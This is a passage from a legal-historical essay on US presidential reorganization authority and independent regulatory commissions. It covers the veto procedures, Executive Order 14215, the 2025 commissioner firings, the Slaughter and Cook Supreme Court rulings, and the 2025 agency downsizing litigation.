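The rules for approving a plan determine how many members must object to stop it. A majority is 218 of the House's 435 members and 51 of the Senate's 100. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. Ending a filibuster, in which senators hold up a bill by prolonging debate, takes 60 senators, so 41 can keep one going. The table assumes that every member votes and that the vice president breaks a tied Senate vote in the president's favor.

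| Procedure | Opponents needed to stop the change | Who gains if Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One-house veto (1949 and 1977 Acts) | 218 representatives or 51 senators | The president |
| Two-house veto (1939 and 1945 Acts) | 218 representatives and 51 senators | The president |
| Ordinary bill facing a filibuster | 218 representatives or 41 senators | The commission |
| Fast-track joint resolution of approval (1984) | 218 representatives or 51 senators | The commission |
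| Disapproval resolution that the president vetoes (1933 Act) | 290 representatives and 67 senators | The president |

If every member votes, opponents need the same number of votes to block a plan under the 1984 procedure as under the one-house veto. The procedures differ when members are absent, undecided or busy with something else, because the 1984 procedure requires supporters, rather than opponents, to find the time and the votes. The EEOC plan took effect in 1978 without a Senate vote, but under the 1984 rules it would have failed without one. The plan would probably have passed, since a Senate committee had unanimously supported it, but someone would have had to bring it to the floor.

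The old default helped presidents, but it did not guarantee that their plans would take effect. The Congressional Research Service counts 103 plans that presidents submitted under the one-house veto, of which 84 took effect.

The 1984 procedure helps the president by removing the filibuster. A group of 41 to 50 senators can block an ordinary bill that moves a commission's functions, but could not block a reorganization plan to do so. This matters most when the president's party has narrow majorities in both houses. With 53 senators, the party could pass a plan without any votes from the other party, but would need seven of those votes to end a filibuster of a bill.

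The 1933 rule gives a commission the least protection. The president needs only 146 representatives or 34 senators to uphold a veto, so a plan could take effect even if large majorities in both houses opposed it. The 1977 Act would have worked much the same way if courts had struck down only its legislative veto.

Whether Congress could grant such power today is uncertain. *Chadha* did not forbid Congress to delegate broad authority to the executive. Burger wrote that officials' use of delegated authority is checked by the law that grants it and the courts that enforce that law. But he also insisted that changing a statute takes the same steps as enacting one, and a reorganization plan changes which body a statute puts in charge. A president relying on a law like the 1933 one could expect a challenge on that ground.

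### Attempts to renew the authority

Reagan was the first president to ask for the authority back. His budget of early 1985 proposed extending the 1984 authority to the end of 1988. Moe wrote in 2001 that Reagan never asked for renewal, but the Congressional Research Service later found this request. A Senate committee held a hearing on a bill, and the next two budgets repeated the request, but Congress took no further action. Since Reagan wanted the existing authority renewed, the ban on abolishing or transferring commissions would presumably have stayed.

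George H. W. Bush apparently did not ask Congress to renew reorganization authority. Clinton's National Performance Review, a project to make government work better, recommended renewal, but Clinton did not ask for it.

George W. Bush sought permanent reorganization authority in early 2002, after the attacks of September 11. At House hearings the next year, supporters argued that the bureaucracy had become too large and complicated for Congress to reorganize through ordinary bills. Two federal employee unions replied that a fast-track vote would deny the public and affected groups the chance to work out their differences. Moe describes critics who objected more fundamentally that a proposal that cannot pass in the usual way has probably failed to persuade enough people. This is a fair point about a bill that loses a vote, but many bills never get one, and the best feature of the fast-track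 procedure is that it can force members to take a position.

In 2004 the House passed a version of Bush's proposal as part of a bill reorganizing the intelligence agencies. It was the only renewal to pass either house between 1985 and 2018. The House version would have made the authority permanent and removed seven limits on plans, including the ban on abolishing or transferring commissions. It would also have let plans abolish enforcement functions.

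Under this version, plans could cover only intelligence agencies and other units officially designated as part of the intelligence community, so it was less dangerous to commissions than the list of deletions suggests. The president could make that designation alone, but would have struggled to classify the FTC's work on false advertising as intelligence. House and Senate negotiators removed the provisions before the bill became law.

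President Obama asked for two years of reorganization authority in January 2012. He wanted to use it first to combine six business and trade bodies, including the Small Business Administration and the Export-Import Bank, none of which was a regulatory commission. His proposal would have allowed plans that created, abolished or merged departments. The Congressional Research Service does not list the ban on abolishing or transferring commissions among the limits the proposal would have removed, so the commissions would apparently have kept their protection.

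Each plan had to be "efficiency-enhancing", meaning the White House budget director expected it to reduce the number of agencies or save money. Obama had said that plans would have to shrink the government and cut costs, but as the Wilson Center's *Obama's Reorganization Plan Faces Long Odds* (2012) pointed out, the bill required only one or the other, so a plan could have merged two agencies without saving money.

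The trade merger met resistance on the day Obama announced it. Max Baucus, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, and Dave Camp, his Republican counterpart in the House, warned against burying the "nimble" trade representative's office in a large bureaucracy. At a Senate hearing, the senior Republican said that Congress had created the Department of Homeland Security and reformed the intelligence agencies through its own legislation. An administration witness answered that the department had been a response to a crisis, so its creation was not enough evidence that Congress and the executive branch were ready for transformative reorganization. Both arguments had merit, but senators had little reason to give up their power to amend a reorganization when the president had already proposed merging agencies they wanted to protect. Neither house voted on the bill.

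Trump did not publicly request the authority in his first term, but his administration supported the aims of bills that members of Congress introduced in 2018. The bills resembled Obama's proposal, and the Congressional Research Service again does not list the commissions' protection among the limits they would have removed.

The Senate committee amended its bill to require approval by three-fifths of the Senate, rather than a simple majority, for any plan not sponsored by at least five members of each party. With all 100 seats filled, 41 senators could therefore have blocked a plan without those sponsors, just as they can block an ordinary bill. The amendment won the bill support from both parties in committee but removed much of the fast track's benefit to a president. The full Senate never took up the bill.

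The general renewal bills of this period left the commissions' protection in place, as far as the Congressional Research Service's descriptions show, but the Reorganizing Government Act of 2025 would remove it.

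## 2025 and 2026: White House review and the end of removal protection

President Trump took control of the commissions without that bill or any other new law. In February 2025 he ordered them to clear their draft rules with the White House. He also began firing Democratic commissioners, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution allowed him to do this at the FTC. The FTC kept its name, its five seats and its functions.

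### Executive Order 14215

Trump signed Executive Order 14215 on February 18, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he argued that all executive power belongs to the president, so every official who uses it must work under the president's supervision. He complained that earlier administrations had let "so-called independent regulatory agencies" issue major rules without presidential review.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, does that review. Since 1981, departments have had to send OIRA their significant draft rules before publishing them. A rule counts as significant if, for example, it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or would raise new legal or policy questions. OIRA examines the costs and benefits, circulates the draft to other agencies and can send it back for more work.

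Reagan's 1981 order, which started this system, left the commissions out, and so did Clinton's 1993 order, which still governs it. No court had required this, but *Humphrey's Executor* had treated the FTC as free of executive control, and many members of Congress regarded the commissions as their own, so a president who included them risked a dispute he might lose. He would also have gained little, because a commissioner who ignored OIRA would have broken no statute, and the president could hardly have dismissed him for neglect of duty.

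Trump ended the exemption and added several controls that had nothing to do with draft rules:

- Under section 3, commissions must send OIRA their proposed and final significant rules before publication. Trump added the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, by name, because the statutory definition he borrowed leaves it out.
- Under section 4, the budget director sets performance standards for the heads of commissions and reports to the president on how well they meet them.
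- Under section 5, the budget director checks whether commissions' spending fits the president's priorities and can adjust their apportionments, the portions in which the budget office releases money that Congress has appropriated. An adjustment can forbid spending on a particular activity or project, as far as other laws permit.
- Under section 6, chairmen must regularly consult the budget director and the president's domestic and economic policy councils, and must submit their strategic plans for clearance. Each commission must also create a post for a White House liaison, to be held by a political appointee.
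- Under section 7, the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general bind every employee of the executive branch. Nobody may take a different position in a rule, in guidance or in court without permission from one of them.

Sections 5 and 7 of the order arguably go further than its best-known part, OIRA review, because they affect cases as well as rules. If the budget director barred the FTC from spending money on a certain kind of investigation, the commissioners could vote to open one but would have no staff time to carry it out. The budget bureau constrained the SEC more crudely in the 1950s, when it held down the commission's whole budget request. Section 5 lets the director block spending on specific activities after Congress has provided the money. The protection that Congress gave the Surface Transportation Board in 2015 would not obviously help, since it covers the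 board's requests to Congress and not how the White House releases the funds.

Section 7 has a similar reach. If the attorney general interpreted "unfair methods of competition" narrowly, the FTC's lawyers would have to argue for that interpretation in court, even if the commissioners disagreed.

Trump instructed officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". Presidents put this phrase in most executive orders, but here it leaves doubt about what the order can do, because applicable law includes any statute that gives a decision to five commissioners.

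The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, meaning its control of interest rates and the supply of money, but covers its supervision and regulation of banks. The Fed's seven governors must therefore send OIRA a draft rule on how much capital a bank should hold, though they can vote on interest rates without consulting anyone. The two jobs are hard to separate because a rule that makes banks hold more capital can also make them lend less.

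### How the review has worked

Commissions had to start submitting rules within 60 days, and OIRA issued interim guidance on how to comply. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,441 regulations from federal agencies in 2025, compared with 68 laws from Congress.

Soon after the commissions came under White House review, that review became less strict for repeals than for new rules. In October 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head, cut the maximum review time for deregulatory actions from 120 days to 28, and to 14 when an agency was repealing a rule it considered unlawful on its face. He also encouraged agencies to skip public comment on such repeals and to justify them with legal arguments instead of economic analysis. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, worried that this would make the analysis less rigorous and the agencies less accountable.

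Her objection bears on the usual argument for reviewing the commissions, that outside economists would make them weigh costs and benefits more carefully. The argument is reasonable, and Trump kept Clinton's requirements for economic analysis and extended them to the commissions. But Dobkin and colleagues observe that in 2025 this analysis was getting less priority than legal argument. In practice, the review served at least as much to advance the president's priorities as to improve the commissions' work.

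The number of drafts that OIRA changes is a poor measure of its influence, because a chairman who regularly consults the White House, as section 6 requires, can settle a rule's contents before anyone drafts it.

In May 2025 Trump issued a separate order telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to propose a wholesale revision of its rules within nine months, rather than waiting for the commission to submit drafts. In June he fired one of its members, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. The remaining commissioners still voted on each rule, but the president had chosen the subject and the timetable, and they knew he had fired a colleague.

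Democratic Party committees sued over section 7 within days of the order. The FEC has six seats, of which one party can hold no more than three, and most decisions need four votes, so that neither party can use it against the other. The committees argued that if the president's interpretation of election law bound the FEC, the leader of one party would decide how the law applied to both. Judge Amir Ali, of the federal district court in Washington, dismissed the suit in June 2025 because the committees had not shown that the White House had tried to dictate the FEC's interpretation of the law, or was about to. He therefore did not decide whether a president could lawfully do so.

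### The firings of 2025

When Trump took office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chairman on his first day, and the outgoing chair, Lina Khan, resigned her seat a few weeks later, as is customary. That left two members from each party. In March, while the Senate was still considering his nominee for the empty seat, Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya.

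Trump wrote to Slaughter and Bedoya that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, roughly what Roosevelt had told William Humphrey in 1933. He accused neither of them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned, leaving Slaughter to pursue the case.

The ABA Journal described the dismissals as part of a campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Trump also fired Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products. The Congressional Research Service found that members of at least eight agencies went to court.

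Lower courts ordered several of the dismissed officers back to work because *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law. The Supreme Court blocked those orders while the cases continued. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), which concerned members of the labor board and a board that hears federal employees' appeals, the Court reasoned that letting a dismissed officer keep using executive power could harm the government more than a wrongful dismissal would harm the officer. It blocked Slaughter's return that September. Trump therefore had working control of the FTC for most of the fifteen months before the Court decided he was entitled to it.

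### *Trump v. Slaughter*

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the FTC's removal protection violated the Constitution. Chief Justice Roberts began with the clause that gives "the executive Power" to one president. A president cannot carry out the laws alone, so Congress creates officers to help him. Roberts argued that these officers use the president's power, not their own. If the president could not dismiss them, they could use that power against his wishes, and voters would not know whom to blame.

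The Constitution has no general clause on removal, so Roberts relied heavily on what the first Congress did in 1789. A bill creating a secretary of foreign affairs had described the secretary as removable by the president. The House struck out those words because they seemed to imply that Congress was granting the removal power, and substituted wording that assumed the president already had it.

*Humphrey's Executor* had depended on the idea that the FTC exercised no executive power, and Roberts showed how later cases had undermined this. In 1976 the Court had treated lawsuits to enforce the law as an executive task, and in *INS v. Chadha* it had said the same of rules that agencies write under powers delegated by Congress. *Chadha*, which had ended Congress's legislative veto over the commissions, therefore also helped to end their removal protection.

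Roberts then went through what the FTC does under some 80 statutes. The agency writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, and he held that all of this is executive. Under his general test, an agency that carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".

The only part of *Humphrey's Executor* that is still valid is its observation that a body with no executive power need not answer to the president. Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own work, and he cited a 1976 ruling that counted gathering information as such work. An independent body could therefore presumably investigate an industry and report to Congress, but it would risk its independence if it could also give companies orders.

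Roberts and Justice Gorsuch, who wrote a concurring opinion, both used the Brownlow Committee's phrase about a headless fourth branch. But the Court went further than the committee, which would have kept removal protection for the members who judged cases. Roberts described the FTC's in-house judging as executive, which put even that protection in doubt.

#### The dissent

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, argued that when the Constitution does not address removal, Congress and the president may settle the matter. More than a dozen presidents had accepted agencies like the FTC. She cited early bodies that a president did not fully control, such as the Sinking Fund Commission, which managed government debt and included the chief justice and the vice president. Roberts answered that a president could have removed those two from the commission while they kept their main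 jobs.

She also thought the majority gave too much weight to accountability to the president, which Congress had tried to balance against stability and impartial treatment. Congress had also relied on *Humphrey's Executor*. Weeks after that decision, the House added removal protection to the bill creating the labor board, expressly to take advantage of the ruling. Roberts replied that Congress cannot gain a president's power by holding it for a long time. He added that agencies free of presidential control tend to become more obedient to Congress, and quoted a 2001 article by Kagan, now one of the dissenters, in support.

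Roberts is more persuasive about what the FTC does. Slaughter herself did not claim that the agency lacked executive power, and that claim would be hard to defend when the agency wins judgments worth billions of dollars. The dissent is stronger on what this power implies for removal. If every officer with executive power must be removable at will, the rule should have no exceptions, but the Court recognized one the same day.

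### *Trump v. Cook*

On August 25, 2025, Trump became the first president in the Federal Reserve's 111 years to try to fire a member of its Board of Governors. He told Lisa Cook, whose term was due to run until 2038, that she was fired. Five days earlier, the director of a federal housing agency had published a letter accusing her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board. Trump demanded her resignation on social media less than half an hour later.

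The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause", but does not define the term. The district court ordered that Cook stay in office while she challenged her dismissal, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices refused. Roberts again wrote the opinion, joined by the three justices who had dissented in *Slaughter* and by Kavanaugh, the only other justice in both majorities.

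The government argued that no court could second-guess a president's finding of cause. Roberts disagreed, because that would turn for-cause protection into employment at will. He also rejected both sides' definitions of "cause". The government wanted it to cover any concern about a governor's conduct, ability or fitness, while Cook wanted to limit it to poor performance in office or ineligibility for the job. Roberts set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A president may not use an accusation as an excuse to find a more congenial replacement. Roosevelt's letter telling Humphrey that their minds did not go along together would plainly not meet this threshold.

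The Court decided the case on a narrower point, that Trump had given Cook neither notice nor a chance to respond. When Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, courts already understood that an officer with a fixed term and protection for cause could not be dismissed without both. Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline for doing so, though perhaps only in writing. The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations were true or would justify her removal.

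Roberts then addressed whether Cook's protection was constitutional, a question the government had not raised. He held that it was, based on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Congress chartered the First Bank in 1791 under directors who answered to private shareholders. At the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, the president appointed only five of 25 directors. The founders had feared that people would lose confidence in a bank if they suspected politicians of manipulating it. Roberts thought the Federal Reserve continued the two banks' tradition.

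The four dissenters gave different reasons. Justice Thomas thought the alleged fraud was cause enough. Justices Alito and Gorsuch objected to settling large questions on an emergency application, and Justice Barrett saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a concurring opinion that any end to the governors' removal protection should come through legislation (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

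Barrett's complaint is fair. The history supports protecting the Federal Reserve's control of interest rates better than it supports protecting its other work. The board also regulates private banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks much like the FTC's work. FTC commissioners lost their protection from removal because they do that kind of work, but the Federal Reserve's governors are protected even when they do it.

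### What the rulings left open

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*. Another agency seeking an exception would probably have to find a comparable body from the founding period. This is a strange test for agencies that regulate things that did not exist then, and the dissent raised the question of how close the resemblance must be.

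Roberts expressly left aside the judges of courts such as the Tax Court, which Congress created outside the ordinary judiciary. It is unclear where that leaves the labor board, which mostly decides cases but also has other duties.

The Court also did not discuss "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, or the career civil service. The administrative law judges who hold trials inside agencies have protection from removal, as do most federal employees. If executive power must run in an unbroken chain from the president to the lowest officer, as Roberts's reasoning suggests, it is not obvious why their protection should survive. Gorsuch noted that the administration had already moved tens of thousands of positions into a category with weaker protection.

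The last open question is whether the FTC should lose its powers along with its removal protection, if Congress would never have granted such powers without that protection. A similar question nearly undid the EEOC in 1984. Roberts observed that the Court usually strikes out the invalid clause and leaves the agency intact, but said the dissenters could argue the point in a future case. For now, the FTC keeps all its powers.

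### What Congress can still require

Congress can no longer count on removal protection for a commission that enforces the law against private parties. The Congressional Research Service lists other tools Congress still has, including reorganizing an agency and writing rules for how the agency must act. The Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind.

| Rule | How it limits the president | How a president might respond |
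|---|---|---|
| Quorum fixed by statute | The Senate can stop the agency from acting by refusing to confirm members | Leave seats empty if an inactive agency suits him |
| Supermajority vote | Combined with a party limit, it can make the agency's action depend on a member from outside his party | Fire members who refuse, or look for agreeable ones |
| Senate consent | He has to nominate people the Senate will accept | Work with the members already in office |
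| Party limit | His party cannot hold every seat | Fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty |
| Required procedures, such as public comment | Courts can cancel a decision that skips a step | Follow the steps and reach the same decision |

*Slaughter* did not strike down party limits, so they are still law. Roberts mentioned partisan balance only as one of several ways lower courts had tried to make sense of *Humphrey's Executor*. But Sotomayor pointed out that a president who can fire members can easily evade a party limit. After the dismissals of March 2025, the FTC's only members were two Republicans. This was legal because the FTC's party limit does not require any members from another party.

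A future president might also challenge the limits themselves. Roberts wrote that Congress may not saddle a president with people he cannot work with, and a rule that reserves seats for people outside the president's party comes fairly close to doing that. But Roberts accepted that the Senate may reject nominees, so he did not claim that presidents may choose their subordinates freely.

A party limit is more useful alongside a supermajority rule. If a commission has five seats, allows at most three members from one party and needs four votes to act, the president's party cannot act alone. Firing the other members does not help, because three votes are still too few. Presidents could still appoint independents or members of the other party who agree with them, so the Senate's consent matters too.

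These rules can all keep a president from using an agency, but they cannot make an agency act when the president prefers that it do nothing. For example, Trump dismissed the FEC's Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub, in early 2025, and after two Republicans had also left, the commission had too few members to make most decisions. Its four-vote rule still prevented either party from misusing it, but candidates who broke the law had less to fear.

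### Responsibility and independence

Supporters of *Slaughter* say it makes regulators accountable to voters again, because voters can hold a president responsible for commissioners the president can fire. *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, by the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that had argued for this result, gives the example of Leachco, a small Oklahoma company. The Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued Leachco for four years over an alleged product hazard. After an administrative law judge sided with the company, the commission erased the ruling so that other companies could not rely on it, then dropped the case.

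The example is a good one, but its support is mixed because the agency judge who first ruled for Leachco had job protection, and the reasoning of *Slaughter* may put that protection at risk too.

One could also argue that the ruling changed little, and both Gorsuch and Sotomayor gave evidence for this. Presidents already chose the chairmen of most commissions and influenced their budgets, and the FTC's priorities had shifted with each administration. Trump had picked the FTC's chairman in January 2025 and would have gained a majority as soon as the Senate confirmed his nominee. On that view, firing the two Democrats gave him a majority sooner and removed two people who could have written dissents.

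The end of removal protection also affects the members who remain. When FERC's commissioners, most of them Trump appointees, rejected his energy secretary's proposal in 2018, they could do so without risking their jobs. A commissioner now would have to consider whether the vote was worth a dismissal, and the president usually would not need to make the threat. The loss of independence may therefore be hardest to see among the president's own appointees, who will disagree with him less often.

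Critics also worry about the combined effect across agencies. *A President Unbound*, an article published by the California Law Review, predicts greater unchecked presidential power. Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but was almost as worried. He wrote that a company out of favor might survive an FCC investigation, but perhaps not a hostile FTC rule and a case from the workplace safety agency as well. He cited the FCC's chairman, who in September 2025 suggested that broadcasters take action over a late-night host's remarks or face more work from his agency. That happened nine months before *Slaughter*, so it is also evidence that a cooperative chairman could pressure companies without the ruling.

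Gorsuch wanted courts to limit how much power Congress can delegate, because he doubted that Congress could take much of it back. A president who now controls the commissions has strong reason to veto a bill that would reclaim their powers, so Congress would need two-thirds of each house to recover powers it delegated by simple majorities. Gorsuch's concern is persuasive even to people who dislike his solution, which would weaken regulators under every president.

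### What absorption still adds

For most of the period since 1935, absorbing a commission into an executive department offered presidents a way around removal protection. A president who wants an agency like the FTC to drop a case can now fire the commissioners who object, and the agency's quorum rule lets the rest continue working. This is quicker than moving the FTC into the Commerce Department, which would require help from Congress and might not change the outcome of the case.

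Transferring a commission's functions to a secretary would still change several things. A secretary can decide alone, but a commission has to vote, even when the president has appointed all its members, and a member who disagrees can publish a dissent before losing the job. Dismissing commissioners also attracts attention and leaves seats that can be filled for a full term only with Senate confirmation, whereas a secretary who receives a new function is normally already in office.

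Absorbing a commission would also have a longer-lasting effect than firing its members. A new president can fire the previous president's commissioners within a day and replace them once the Senate confirms successors, but cannot return a function to a commission without a change in the law. A transfer would therefore still be worthwhile for someone who wanted to end the independent regulation of an industry even under later presidents who might prefer to keep it.

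The more serious risk is that a reorganization could bypass the rules that Congress can still write, such as quorums, supermajorities and party limits. These rules apply to the commission as a body and do not automatically follow a function to its next holder. If Congress required four votes out of five to approve a license, and a later reorganization gave licensing to a cabinet secretary, the four-vote rule would not bind the secretary. Now that removal protection has gone, these rules provide most of a commission's remaining insulation, so preventing the transfer of its functions matters more than it did when members were hard to fire.

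The same is true at the Federal Reserve, where removal protection survives. *Cook* protects the governors' tenure but does not guarantee their powers. If Congress moved bank supervision to the Treasury, each governor would keep a 14-year term and the right to a hearing before dismissal, but would no longer oversee banks.

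## 2025 and 2026: moving and closing agencies without reorganization authority

Only Congress could make such a transfer today, because the president's authority to submit reorganization plans expired in 1984. President Trump began shrinking the government in 2025 without that authority. He ordered agencies to plan mass layoffs, told eleven small bodies to cut back to what the law strictly required, and started to close the Education Department. The Supreme Court let much of this go ahead while lawsuits continued. But the administration asked Congress for a law to put the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) inside a department, and Congress did not pass one.

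### What a president can change by order

A president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills by executive order. No statute now lets a president move functions, so one that Congress has given to a commission by statute stays there until another statute moves it.

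The Congressional Research Service lists delegation among the ways a president can still rearrange the government without a reorganization act. Some statutes give a function to the president personally, and Section 301 of Title 3 of the U.S. Code lets him delegate it to a department head or another Senate-confirmed official. He can later take it back and give it to someone else. He cannot move a commission's functions this way, because the law does not assign them to him.

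Many other functions belong to a department's secretary, who can usually decide which office does the work. A secretary can close an office that an earlier secretary set up, but generally not one that Congress created by name.

Agencies can also lay people off, which federal law calls a reduction in force. The law has detailed rules about who is laid off first, giving veterans and long-serving employees preference in keeping their jobs, but very few about how many people an agency must keep.

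Withholding money is legally harder. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who asks Congress to cancel spending can withhold the money for 45 days of session, but must then release it unless Congress has agreed. In August 2025 Trump proposed cancelling more than $4 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that most of the money would expire before the 45 days ran out. The Supreme Court let him keep withholding it, mainly because it doubted that the aid groups challenging him could sue over a breach of the act.

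Finally, a president can leave seats empty. When Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board fell to two members, one short of the quorum its statute requires. It could not decide cases for most of that year.

All these methods can stop an agency from using its powers, but only delegation lets anyone else use them. The damage is also legally easier to undo than a transfer, because the next president can hire people without asking Congress. However, experienced staff who have found other jobs may not come back.

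### The downsizing orders

In February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14210, which told agencies to "promptly undertake preparations to initiate large-scale reductions in force", starting with offices whose work no statute required. In most cases, agencies could hire only one person for every four who left. Each agency head had to report whether all or part of the agency should be eliminated or merged. The White House budget office and the government's personnel office then asked agencies for detailed layoff and reorganization plans.

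Two further orders directed small agencies to drop everything that no statute required and reduce the rest to the legal minimum. The first, also in February, named four agencies, including the U.S. Institute of Peace. The second, in March, named seven, including the Institute of Museum and Library Services, which gives grants to libraries, and the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, which helps employers and unions settle disputes.

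The minimum is hard to determine. A statute may require a mediation service to help settle labor disputes without specifying how many mediators it should employ. The federal mediation service put nearly all of its staff on leave, and a federal court in Rhode Island ordered a halt. According to Just Security, the court reasoned that the government was trying to eliminate the service's core programs although Congress had neither repealed them nor changed their funding. The same court issued a final ruling against the dismantling in November 2025.

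The states that brought that case could point to a near-shutdown. A smaller cut would be much harder to challenge. Since *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), courts have ordered agencies to take specific actions that a statute requires, but have declined to hear general complaints that an agency is doing its job badly. An agency that still provides its required services, even slowly, has arguably met its legal minimum.

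### *Trump v. AFGE*

A coalition led by a union, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), brought the main challenge to the layoffs, arguing that a president could not order a reorganization on this scale without authority from Congress. In May 2025 Susan Illston, a federal district judge in San Francisco, agreed and stopped the layoffs at most major departments. The government replied that presidents have always told agencies to economize, and that Congress had clearly expected layoffs because it had written rules for them.

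The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted 2 to 1 not to suspend Illston's order. Judge Fletcher (2025), writing for the majority, found that Trump's order "far exceeds the president's supervisory powers" and that the government had identified no statute authorizing it, according to NTD's *Appeals Court Denies Trump Admin’s Bid to Stay Order Blocking Mass Firings* (2025).

On July 8 the Supreme Court suspended Illston's order, with only Justice Jackson dissenting. The majority thought the government would probably succeed in showing that the executive order was lawful. But it took no position on any agency's layoff plans, which "are not before this Court", as quoted by SCOTUSblog. Justice Sotomayor, who usually voted against the administration in such cases, agreed. The executive order had told agencies to plan "consistent with applicable law", and she thought the lower court should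 consider whether they had.

The Court's ruling was a narrower legal win for Trump than it looked. It concerned an instruction to plan lawful layoffs, which is hard to fault on its face, and left largely unresolved whether a president may gut an agency that Congress created. The practical win was large, though, because agencies could dismiss people while the courts decided whether the dismissals were legal.

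The unions needed to see the plans to test them, but the government refused to hand them over, arguing that they were internal deliberations. In September 2025 a Ninth Circuit panel cancelled the suspended injunction but refused to protect the documents from disclosure. In December Illston told the government to also search for relevant messages from senior officials, including the budget director, Russell Vought, and Elon Musk, who had led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team.

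On January 5, 2026, the full Ninth Circuit declined to reconsider. According to Shaw's *9th Circuit Denies Rehearing in Trump Mass Layoff Suit*, Fletcher and a colleague wrote that the district court obviously needed to read the plans to decide whether they were legal. Judge Patrick Bumatay, joined by four others, answered that anyone could now demand an agency's private papers just by adding a claim that officials had exceeded their powers. Bumatay's concern about future cases is reasonable, but his approach would have made these plans nearly impossible to review, since the Supreme Court had made their contents the question to be decided. The case went back to Illston so that the unions could get the documents and she could rule for the first time on the plans themselves.

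### *McMahon v. New York*

The Education Department case was closer to outright abolition. On March 11, 2025, Secretary Linda McMahon announced about 1,400 layoffs, which together with resignations would cut the department's staff roughly in half. Nine days later Trump ordered her to do everything the law allowed to "facilitate the closure" of the department. He then announced that student loans would move to the Small Business Administration and special education to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

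A group of states, school districts and unions sued. In May Myong Joun, a federal district judge in Boston, ordered the department to reinstate the employees it had laid off and barred the two transfers. The government accepted that only Congress could close the department. It described the layoffs as ordinary management and said the remaining staff could do everything the statutes required.

The Supreme Court suspended Joun's order on July 14 without giving reasons. The majority may have thought that the layoffs were lawful, that the states had no right to sue over them, or that fired employees should have taken their complaints elsewhere. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, dissented, arguing that a president who cannot abolish a department also cannot fire the people it needs to function. She had agreed with the majority in *AFGE* six days earlier, but saw this case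 differently because the education layoffs had already happened and the president had announced their purpose.

In November 2025 the Education Department signed agreements under which the Labor Department would run many of its grant programs for schools and colleges, and three other departments would run smaller ones. The agreements move the work but leave the Education Secretary legally responsible for the programs. A school district that deals with Labor Department staff and managers may not notice the distinction. The plaintiffs in Massachusetts added the agreements to their complaint. The Supreme Court's temporary order did not settle whether the agreements are legal.

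The Community Voice reported that senators of both parties on the appropriations committee rebuked the attempt to dismantle the department when they wrote its 2026 funding bill. A later law, which ended the autumn 2025 government shutdown, reversed the layoffs made during the shutdown and barred new ones until the end of January 2026. Congress could therefore restrain layoffs directly when the president needed it to pass a funding bill.

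The administration went further with the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), which distributed foreign aid. A 1998 law had kept USAID as a separate agency. Trump made his secretary of state its acting head, and the State Department and USAID cancelled most of USAID's programs and dismissed most of its staff. In July 2025 the State Department took over what was left. Congress had not voted to abolish the agency. The legal limit on reorganization protects an agency only if a court enforces it in time.

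### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

The Consumer Product Safety Commission writes safety standards for household products and gets dangerous ones recalled. Congress created it in 1972 with five seats, no more than three of which can go to members of one party. In 2025 it became the first well-known commission the Trump administration tried to absorb into a department.

#### From five members to one

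In May 2025 the three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) voted to bar DOGE staff, who had come to dismiss some employees, from its headquarters. Later that day they learned by email that Trump had fired them (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members*, 2026). Matthew Maddox, a federal judge in Maryland, reinstated them in June, but the Supreme Court suspended his ruling in July by a vote of 6 to 3. After *Slaughter*, an appeals court held that the firings were lawful, and Maddox closed the case on November 30, 2026 (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026).

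The firings left two Republicans, Peter Feldman and Douglas Dziak. The CPSC's statute normally requires three members for a quorum, allows two to act as a quorum for six months if the other seats are vacant, and makes no provision for one. Dziak left in August 2025. Shortly before that, he and Feldman used three documents to delegate the commission's powers over rules, enforcement and cases to Feldman. Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026) describes him as running the agency alone under those delegations.

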